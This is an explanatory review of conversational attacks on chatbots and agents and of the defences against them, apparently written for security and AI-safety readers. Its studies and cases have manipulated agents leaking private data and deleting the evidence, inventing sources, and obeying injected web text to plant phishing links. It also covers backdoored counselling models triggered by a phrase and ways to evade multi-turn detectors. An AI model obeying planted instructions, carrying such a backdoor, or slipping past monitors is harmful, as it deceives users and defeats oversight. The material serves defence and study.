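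The last column comes from comparing what people told the chatbot with their profiles on the recruitment site. Zhan and colleagues could check 61 people's statements about whether they had lied to the chatbot, and 57 of those statements were accurate.

Ratings of trust predicted behaviour poorly. People rated the direct chatbots as riskier and less trustworthy, yet more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot of any kind disclosed something. Some protected themselves by giving false or vague answers, so a count of disclosures overstates how much people trusted the chatbots.

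The trial shows less clearly how much of the effect came from trust and how much from being asked. The benign chatbot seldom requested personal data, so its users had little reason to offer any. A better comparison is a web form that asked for the same kind of information in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, and 6% answered every request, compared with over 80% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. But the form was voluntary, while the participants were paid to hold a conversation that a real user could leave, and answering questions is the easiest way to keep a conversation going.

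Most of what people disclosed was not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health or income less often. But the attack was easy to set up, since it needed only one system prompt and no special training, and the smaller models can run on ordinary computers. The largest model obtained the most data, partly because it produced several questions in quick succession.

### A false notice in a genuine reply

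A user can be led to follow a harmful reply even when the system's operator is honest. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, shows how a stranger's web page can put a phishing link into an answer from ChatGPT. eWeek's report, *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), notes that the attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself.

In Permiso's example, a user opened a page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. The page contained an indirect prompt injection, which ChatGPT followed. Its reply gave an accurate summary of a software project, then a notice that somebody had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. The notice was formatted like the rest of the answer, and nothing marked it as text from the page. Permiso got the same result with an ordinary web page on its own server, and says the fault lies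 in how ChatGPT displayed outside content, not in Firefox.

In another version, the reply showed a QR code. A user can hover over a link to see where it leads, and a password manager will not fill in a password on an unfamiliar site. A QR code bypasses both checks, because the user opens the address on a phone instead of the computer.

The accurate summary probably makes the notice more convincing. A user who compares the first few sentences with the page will find them correct and may then accept the rest.

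Mehr News Agency, citing The Register, names the researcher as Andi Ahmeti and says it is unclear whether the flaw has been completely fixed. OpenAI's reviewers first said they could not reproduce the problem. After Permiso sent a fuller report, they classed it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had also found the flaw.

Permiso sells security products, and its screenshots show only that ChatGPT displayed the links. The company gives no success rate over repeated attempts and did not test whether anyone would click them.

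### What people notice

Attacks like this would matter less if users reliably spotted manipulated answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often users do by giving 303 people realistic office and everyday tasks to complete with the help of an AI agent that the researchers had secretly manipulated.

Each participant did three of nine scenarios. In five of the nine, hidden instructions in a document or web page changed the agent's work. In one, they raised a patient's score on a depression questionnaire, and in another they improved a job applicant's ranking. Three other scenarios involved the agent's memory. In one of these, the agent copied a note about heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking. In the last scenario, the description of a ride-booking tool led the agent to add $10 to a competitor's price. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old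 model, and the manipulation worked in 98.9% of trial runs, so nearly every participant faced a real attack.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The weakest was a disclaimer at the start, the second was a small reminder next to every reply, and the strongest was an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious and stayed until the user acknowledged it. After each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

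The rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer people could say what had gone wrong (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert). Only 24% remembered seeing the disclaimer.

*Are You Sure?* presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it seems to be a share of tasks. No whole number of people out of the 183 in that group gives 8.6%, while 47 of their 549 tasks does. Across all three groups, 85 people, or 28%, noticed at least one attack. People therefore missed most of the attacks, but more of them noticed at least one than the 8.6% implies.

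The reported group sizes are also inconsistent, since the text describes three balanced groups of about 100 but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. Both outperformed the disclaimer by too much for chance alone to explain, provided the groups were otherwise comparable.

How much the alert helped depended on the task.

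| Task | What the attack did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | put an odd spelling in a letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | turned off the search and invented sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport | raised a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering e-mail | sent out private data and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

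Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of checking. Rereading a letter takes seconds, but confirming a fare means looking it up elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, although each rate in the last column is probably based on only 20 people. It also means that users who miss an attack are not always careless. The inflated fare looked like any other fare, so they could not have detected it by studying the screen more closely.

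An alert on a suspicious reply is also a hint that something is wrong, so somebody who has just dismissed one may report noticing a problem because of the alert and not the reply. *Are You Sure?* describes no group that did the same tasks without an attack, so the study can't show how many people would have said "unsure" about a clean result. A real product would also have to detect the suspicious reply before it could alert anybody.

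People who missed the attack despite seeing reminders or alerts often reported trusting the system more afterwards. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Warnings may therefore reassure customers without making them any safer.

Some of the study's other conclusions go further than its data. Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other users. With the disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for others, a gap that could be chance. They also argue that people recognise a risky task but don't act on it. Their evidence is that participants rated the severity of the medical manipulation at 4.33 out of 5 but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the severity question in the sample questionnaire reveals the attack, so participants who rated it as serious may have had no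 idea of it while they worked.

People who trusted the agent less during a task noticed attacks more often (23% compared with 7%). The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since noticing something odd could make people trust the agent less. People who felt sure they could identify problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, about the same as the 8.9% noticed by less confident people.

### Approving one request after another

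A system can also ask the user before it acts, but this works only if people read the request. Most of the good data on whether they do comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

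A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, though a person can reject a plan they dislike even if it is safe.

To measure carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command that everyone should refuse. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who met it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

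The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so they may have been less careful than a programmer working with a real database. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline over the session could also partly reflect who reached the later requests, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, which now replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

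Long sessions make this worse because of the number of approval requests, not the number of turns. A programmer can type one instruction and get fifty requests while the agent carries it out. The shop's assistant might ask a customer for approval once in ten turns. A customer who rarely sees these requests may read them properly, so Anthropic's rates would be a poor estimate for the shop.

Refusing once may not be enough, because an agent following planted instructions can try another command with the same effect. If a user had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each command, they would refuse three in a row only about 0.25% of the time. The real figure should be higher, since someone who has just refused a dangerous command will probably look harder at the next one. Confirmation is best treated as one defense among several.

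### Rapport, gradual guidance and persuasion

When a chatbot is designed to elicit personal information, a conversation gives it time to build rapport. The volunteers who talked to Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot described it as supportive, and one compared it to messaging a friend. They also liked that its questions followed from what they had just said. When one person wanted career advice, the user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age, and the person had to repeat the question to return it to the topic. Relevant questions seem to raise less suspicion, and a chatbot can ask them only after it has learned something about the user.

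That is a simple form of personalisation. It is harder to say whether a chatbot becomes more dangerous as it learns more about somebody. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Greshake and colleagues, who warned of personalised scams, measured the effect of adding personal details while keeping everything else the same.

Gradual guidance means moving a person towards a goal in steps that each seem reasonable. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, built a counselling chatbot that does this for attackers. Two attackers, one playing the client and the other the counsellor, contribute practice conversations to the chatbot's training data. These conversations teach the model to associate a certain expression with a certain kind of advice. A real client who later happens to use that expression activates the backdoor, even if the attackers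 are absent.

If r* is a reply that serves the attacker, h the conversation history and h̃ the same history with the trigger in it, the attackers want

π(r* | h̃) / π(r* | h) ≫ 1

while the model behaves almost normally whenever the trigger is absent. An operator who tests the chatbot without the trigger would therefore find an ordinary counsellor.

The simplest version of the attack changes only the reply right after the trigger. Another spreads the advice over a planned sequence of three replies. The most ambitious version trains the model on up to fifteen replies, so that it keeps steering the conversation towards the goal even when the client hesitates or changes the subject. A client who examined any single reply might see nothing wrong.

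Xia and colleagues report that all three versions of the attack worked on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, with two collections of counselling dialogues. Filters on the training data let nearly all the poisoned conversations through, and three other defences left much of the attack working. The study did not involve patients, so it shows that a model can keep pushing in one direction, but not whether anybody would go along with it.

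The attack may also take more work than a two-person plot suggests. There were less than 10% as many poisoned replies as replies in the clean data. In a collection with 30,000 replies, that limit would allow almost 200 poisoned conversations of fifteen replies each. A developer who noticed that two contributors had supplied that many conversations would have reason to inspect them.

Long conversations may lead to harm even without an attacker. Xia and colleagues cite an October 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a patient with epilepsy to stop taking prescribed medication and to hide this from her doctors. No court has yet tested these allegations.

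Research on persuasion provides better evidence on whether people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues describe four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

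The AI's advantage over experts seems to have come mostly from supplying more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. This matters for trust because readers can check only so many claims. If a reply contains twenty claims and each takes a minute to verify, most people will accept some unchecked.

The experiments concern persuasion and not deception, and raising money for a charity is a legitimate aim. They also compare conversations with AI to conversations with people, so they can't show how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single well-written message.

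### The comparison with ordinary fraud

Much of this is social engineering, the old practice of manipulating people into giving up information or access, in a new medium. Human fraudsters also build rapport, offer sympathy and ask for a little more each time. The false notice about a new device is a standard phishing message. People clicked through security warnings without reading them long before language models existed, and the usual advice, to check through a separate channel before acting, is still sound.

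The most obvious difference between a chatbot and a human fraudster is scale. A fraudster on the telephone can talk to one victim at a time, while a chatbot running on a single system prompt can hold thousands of sympathetic conversations at once. Automated phishing e-mails already reach millions of people, but they can't patiently answer questions as a chatbot can. How much money or data criminals have gained this way is unknown, because these studies involve volunteers, testers and demonstrations and don't count real victims.

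For security, the more important difference is who appears to be speaking. A fraudster who poses as a bank has to imitate it, and the imitation leaves clues such as a misspelt address. In Permiso's demonstration, the user is on the real ChatGPT website and the real ChatGPT writes the reply. Phishing training teaches people to check the sender, but here that check confirms that the message is from ChatGPT, even though its content came from a stranger's web page.

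The user also started the exchange. Li and colleagues argue that people ask whether an unexpected e-mail is safe, but judge an agent's work by whether the task is done. Their participants' comments fit this argument. For example, one user missed the warnings while concentrating on the problem. But the experiment had no phishing e-mail for comparison, so it can't show that people are more credulous with an agent.

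A direct test of users' trust in an assistant would put the same false security notice in an e-mail, on a web page and in an assistant's reply, and count how many people follow it in each case. If some people saw the notice in the assistant's first reply and others saw it after ten helpful replies, the test would also separate the effect of the trusted name from the effect of the conversation. None of the studies covered here made either comparison.

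## Defences that take the whole conversation into account

People miss most manipulated replies, so an operator needs defences that don't depend on people noticing them. A common defence is a guardrail, which is a filter or classifier outside the model. Many guardrails check one message at a time.

A user might ask "How much would be too much?" after messages about salting a soup or after messages about drugging somebody's drink. A filter that reads only the newest message receives the same text in both cases, so it has to give both the same score. Better training can't fix this, because the earlier messages that distinguish the two chats aren't in the filter's input.

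Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this failure Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). A conversation breaks the rules as a whole, although every turn looks acceptable. If g scores a turn tᵢ by itself and G scores it along with the history, then

maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, but maxᵢ G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the levels at which each detector raises an alarm.

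### Input: ranking who may give instructions

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of roles that a model learns in training. The training examples include conflicts between instructions from roles of different rank, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked role. The examples also need to include harmless requests, or the model would learn to ignore its users. If the shop's system prompt limits refunds to £50, the model should keep to the limit when a customer claims that it doesn't apply today. It should treat an instruction in a product review as part of the review.

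The ranking applies throughout the conversation, so the £50 limit still holds at turn 20. But it settles who may give instructions, and a gradual jailbreak like Crescendo doesn't depend on that. Every message in such an attack comes from the user, who is entitled to ask questions, and no single question has to contradict the operator. The ranking also works only if the model can tell who wrote what. In the role-confusion experiments, attacks succeeded far more often when the model's internal representations separated the roles less clearly.

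### Processing: a risk score that carries over

Mishra and colleagues' framework keeps a running score outside the model. After each turn, it calculates three signals:

- S₁, drift, is the distance in meaning between the conversation's opening purpose and its current state.
- S₂, accumulation, measures how complete a profile the replies have built up of a person, company or place.
- S₃, the compliance trend, measures how quickly refusals have become rarer over the last few turns.

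The score is a weighted sum, with these default weights:

CRA(t) = 0.35 S̃₁(t) + 0.45 S₂(t) + 0.20 S̃₃(t)

The tildes mark signals rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. By default, a score of 0.45 triggers a warning.

Accumulation grows faster than the number of facts disclosed. If a person's profile has six equally sensitive entries, such as employer, location and contact details, S₂ for that person alone is the cube of the share disclosed. Three entries give 0.125 and five give 0.58. Someone who asks the shop's assistant for another customer's details one at a time would therefore set off few alarms at first and many later.

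Mishra and colleagues tested the framework on synthetic eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because all the conversations are the same length, a detector can't tell them apart by counting turns. In CoSafe, an older collection, every gradual attack has three turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting turns alone gives an AUROC of 1.

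The weighted sum did little better than guessing. Some of the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and these contained more names and places than attacks on invented people. The accumulation signal therefore scored many of these harmless conversations higher than the attacks.

A small neural network called CRA-Net, which reads the same signals and a few others turn by turn, did much better. But it lost part of its advantage when GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations. Mishra and colleagues then trained a version, CRA-Net DA, to ignore features that identify the type of attack.

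| Detector | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, reworded | False alarms, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.57 | 73% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 | 0.83 | 43% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last column uses thresholds chosen to catch 90% of attacks. In the bottom row, an ordinary model that read everything made no mistakes, which raises the question of whether the framework is needed. Mishra and colleagues consider that model too slow and costly to run on every session, and using it would send private conversations to another company.

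CRA-Net DA also scored 0.93 on human-written attacks, but it did badly on unfamiliar types. When it was trained on four types of attack and tested on the fifth, its average AUROC was 0.65. When the fifth type was requests split into harmless-looking fragments, its AUROC was 0.26, which is worse than guessing.

CRA-Net DA's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the threshold. The system flagged every ordinary chat used to estimate false alarms at a threshold of 0.476, but none of 1,000 at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher value, but they chose it using those same 1,000 chats, so the zero is partly a result of that choice. They also report that raising the threshold increased the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold can't catch more of the same attacks, so these two figures can't both be measurements on the same test set.

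### Warning before the harm

A detector that waits for a forbidden reply may be too late. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, therefore predict when the first violation will happen. Their system, RECAST, compares the newest turn with both recent and older parts of the conversation. It then estimates πₜ(h), the probability that the first violation will come exactly h turns from now. The risk over the next three turns is

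Rₜ = πₜ(1) + πₜ(2) + πₜ(3)

and RECAST gives a warning when Rₜ passes a threshold.

In one example, two conversations about preventing car theft stay similar for four turns, and both score at most 0.11. At turn 5, one of them starts to combine the earlier answers into a list of weaknesses, and its score jumps to 0.85. At turn 6, the model explains how to steal a car. The other conversation stays on prevention and triggers no warning.

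RECAST warned of 88.3% of violations, on average 2.41 turns before they occurred, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. That rate rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. It was highest for privacy, at 24.6%, which is a problem for a shop whose customers regularly ask about addresses and orders.

The warnings stopped fewer attacks than one would expect from the 88.3%. Against four automated attacks on three older models, RECAST cut the average success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. Adding a separate guard model lowered it to 40.4%. Lin and colleagues had left two of the four attacks out of the training data, and a live attacker, unlike a recorded conversation, can change course.

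### Having the model assess the conversation

Turning on reasoning made Grok much harder to attack, though that reasoning was not designed for security. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about the conversation itself before every reply. The model first lists signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a gradual escalation. It then makes the best case for both an innocent and a hostile reading, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these scores to assign a risk from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with caution or declines.

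Making the case for both a harmless and a hostile reading is meant to stop the model from settling on an answer too early. A nurse's question about overdoses, for example, looks suspicious if the model considers only the hostile reading.

Miah and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to copy assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, penalising it more for rating the risk one point too low than one point too high. The training data also included harmless conversations about sensitive subjects.

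| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Average success of seven attacks | Harmless but sensitive prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, an earlier reasoning defence | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR shows how easily a defence can look good by refusing too much. TRACE avoids over-refusing on the prompts tested, but at least part of that test consists of single prompts, so the 93.3% is weak evidence of how it handles harmless conversations that run for twenty turns. There is some evidence from longer chats, where TRACE flagged manipulation in almost no turns of ordinary conversations. In multi-turn attacks, the share flagged rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh.

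The training recipe worked about as well on Qwen3-8B, where average attack success fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. TRACE also beat the other defences on the two attacks missing from its training data, but those attacks still succeeded about 20% of the time. Repeated attempts remain a problem too, as a strong single-turn attack succeeded on 38.3% of requests when allowed ten tries at each, down from 90.8%.

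### Output: reading the reply with the exchange

Some replies are harmful only in the context of earlier turns. If a user gets the model to adopt code words at turn 2, a classifier that reads only the reply at turn 9 may let harmful instructions through because they look like a soup recipe.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions. The researchers tested the system with thousands of hours of attempted attacks. They graded replies against a list of topics that a full answer should cover, so a vague or mostly useless reply didn't count as a successful attack.

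The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), deals with disguised output like the code words by using exchange classifiers, which judge the reply in its conversational context. To save computation, it runs a lightweight check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flags. It also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and so reuse computation the model has already done.

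With c₁ and c₂ for the cost of the two checks and q for the share of exchanges that the cheap one flags, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

If a cheap check screens every exchange and passes 2% of them to a check that uses 50 times as much compute, the average compute per exchange is only twice that of the cheap check alone. The drawback is that an attack succeeds if either check misses it. If each check catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the pair catches about 90%.

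*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports fewer false alarms than earlier work and concludes that the system is practical for commercial use. An exchange classifier still can't detect a plan split across separate chats.

### When more context makes detection worse

Giving a detector the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that it can use it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested GradSafe, which reads signals inside the model. GradSafe calculates the gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's parameters to make it begin its answer with "Sure". For harmful requests, this direction tends to be similar. The score is

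S(x) = cos(gradient for x, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

The researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. Scoring three messages at a time gave an AUROC of 0.98 against harmless model-written conversations, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with AI. A threshold that flagged 9% of the model-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

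| User messages scored together | AUROC, attacks written by people | AUROC, successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

All these scores use the real chats for comparison. The likely explanation is that harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction. Crescendo's messages are so mild that they scored lower than ordinary chats, although nobody designed the attack to fool this detector.

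GradSafe reads only the user's messages in this test, but the harmful material in a Crescendo attack is mostly in the replies. The results are therefore weak evidence against exchange classifiers, which read both. The results are also specific to Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, GradSafe performed close to chance in every setting, and it did slightly better with the full history than with single messages. An operator who changes models would have to test the detector again.

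### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that existed before the defence did. Some of those attacks adjust each message to the last reply, but nobody redesigned them to get around the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection fail when attackers redesign their attacks in this way, even if the defences had held up against a fixed set of attacks.

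The two kinds of test measure different things. Let s(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. A fixed test reports

the average of s(a, D) over a in A₀

where A₀ is a set of known attacks. An adaptive test looks for

the maximum of s(a, D) over a in A(B)

where A(B) contains every attack that the attacker could find with a budget B of time and queries. A defence can bring the average close to zero and leave the maximum near 100%, because blocking a thousand known attacks doesn't stop somebody from finding another.

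Because TRACE's list of eleven manipulation cues is public, attackers can write messages that avoid them, as Miah and colleagues acknowledge. If a risk score rises with drift, an attacker can try to keep it low by returning to the original topic now and then. Warnings also help attackers by showing which message went too far. Mishra and colleagues therefore advise operators to explain an intervention without revealing the threshold.

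Such detectors are still useful, because finding a new attack takes effort and many people who misuse a shop's assistant will try something they saw online and give up if it fails. But the 14.5% in TRACE's results is only the average success rate of seven known attacks. An attack designed to beat TRACE could succeed more often, so when a lot of money is at stake, the operator should plan for the detector to fail.

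### Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The shop could limit the order tool to the logged-in customer's orders and the refund tool to the card used for the purchase. Neither rule depends on the model's judgement, so nothing said in the conversation can change them. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to the ways data can leave the system.

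Restricting tools isn't enough if a permitted tool can do harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of e-mail. If the assistant is allowed to send e-mail, an injected instruction can make it send private data in a message that looks ordinary.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to e-mail them a summary of a kettle's reviews.

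1. A planning model reads the customer's request but none of the reviews. It writes a short program that searches for the reviews, has them summarised and e-mails the summary to the customer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the reviews and writes the summary. It can't call tools or send instructions to the planner.
4. The software labels the summary with its sources and with who may read it.
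5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A planted review can still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a refund to the program, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the review. The labels matter when untrusted text supplies a value for a legitimate step. If a customer asks for a refund of whatever amount the reviews mention, the planner may include a refund, but the policy can use the labels to reject an amount that came from a review.

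In a dialogue, the labels have to last from one turn to the next. If the application adds the summary to the history and the planner reads that history at the next turn, the reviewer's text still reaches the planner. The application could give the planner only the customer's messages, but then the planner couldn't determine what "refund the second one you mentioned" refers to. The same problem arises with labels on persistent memory.

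A policy that checks one tool call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several calls, just as a filter that reads one message at a time can miss harm spread over several messages. It may allow each of ten £50 refunds, although together they exceed what any customer should get. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to check plans before they run. CaMeL's own plans are hard to check this way because they are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that features inherited from Python, such as variables whose type can change, make it difficult to prove in advance where data will go.

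Meta's "Rule of Two" is simpler and needs no new software architecture. Unless a person supervises it, an agent may have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, can access private data or sensitive systems, and can change something or communicate with the outside. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers actions that send no data to the attacker, such as issuing a refund.

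### Which refunds and lookups each one blocks

The shop's assistant has all three properties, since it reads reviews, opens order records and issues refunds. Removing the reviews wouldn't be enough to satisfy the Rule of Two, because the order records contain gift notes. The shop would also have to keep the notes out of the model's input, or have staff approve every refund.

| Defence | What it blocks | What still gets through | Useful function lost |
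|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | lookups of other customers' orders; refunds to a new card | an unwanted refund to the customer's own card | help with a gift that somebody else ordered; refunds when the old card has expired |
| CaMeL | refunds and lookups that a planted review asks for | a false summary; a dishonest customer's own request | tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, such as a seller's return instructions |
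| Rule of Two | refunds without approval in any chat that includes reviews | refunds that staff approve by mistake | an instant refund after a question about reviews |
| Risk score across turns | some refunds that a customer argues for over many messages | slow or unfamiliar attacks | instant refunds in harmless chats that set off an alarm |

CaMeL and the Rule of Two mainly protect honest customers from strangers. They do little to stop a customer who spends ten messages persuading the assistant that an undamaged kettle arrived broken, because the planner is supposed to obey the customer and the refund goes to the right card for a real order. To limit this kind of fraud, the shop needs a refund tool that caps the amount and number of refunds, or a member of staff who reviews the larger ones.

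For this shop, least privilege is the obvious place to start. It blocks the worst lookups completely, though it makes the service somewhat less convenient for a few customers. A risk score is more useful when the text itself is harmful, as with dangerous advice, because there is no tool to restrict.

The testers of Claude Code approved many dangerous commands, so human approval is a weaker safeguard than the Rule of Two implies.

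### The cost of checking every turn

A detector that seems accurate on single turns can interrupt a lot of conversations. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 20-turn conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep false alarms to 1% of conversations, the detector could wrongly flag only about one turn in 2,000. Errors within a conversation are probably related, so fewer conversations would have a false alarm, but some customers would get several. These are likely to be customers with sensitive questions, such as someone who needs to hide a delivery from a violent partner.

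Real attacks are rare, which makes the alarms hard to act on. Suppose the shop has 10,000 such conversations a day, ten of them attacks, and the detector catches nine. It would also flag about 1,800 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. Staff who check alarms all day would soon stop expecting to find anything.

The shop could wait for two flags before it intervenes. With the same independent errors, only 1.7% of harmless conversations would then trigger a false alarm, but the shop would not act on an attacker's first flagged message. The shop could also let the chat continue after an alarm and hold back only refunds. If one conversation in twenty involves a refund, about 90 customers a day would wait for a member of staff, instead of 1,800 losing their chat.

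Some defences also make the model less useful without any warning. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, tested nine defences on single prompts and found that they can reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Some turned safe replies into harmful ones. Attacks can also succeed less often because the model no longer understands disguised requests, and such a model may also have trouble with unusual but honest ones.

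Some of these methods add little delay. RECAST added about 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the time the models took to answer. TRACE writes about 250 extra tokens before each reply in a harmless conversation, a delay that a customer might notice. In Mishra and colleagues' implementation, calculating the three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation but 1.7 seconds at 128 turns, because the code reprocesses the whole history each turn. Updating only what has changed should avoid most of that delay.

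The loss of privacy is harder to measure. A risk score has to keep something from every turn, while a filter that checks one message at a time can discard each message immediately. Mishra and colleagues' accumulation signal records which people a conversation has mentioned, what it has revealed about them and how sensitive each fact is. Anyone who broke into the system could use that record more easily than the chats themselves.

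Catching attackers who split a request across several chats would require linking a customer's conversations over weeks, and perhaps linking accounts that seem to belong to the same person. A shop that is mainly worried about false refunds has little reason to do this, because its payment records already show who gets too many. The provider of a general assistant that might help somebody build a weapon has a better reason, but it would have to monitor millions of people who never ask about weapons. It could keep only the scores and delete the text, but then nobody could check whether an alarm was justified.
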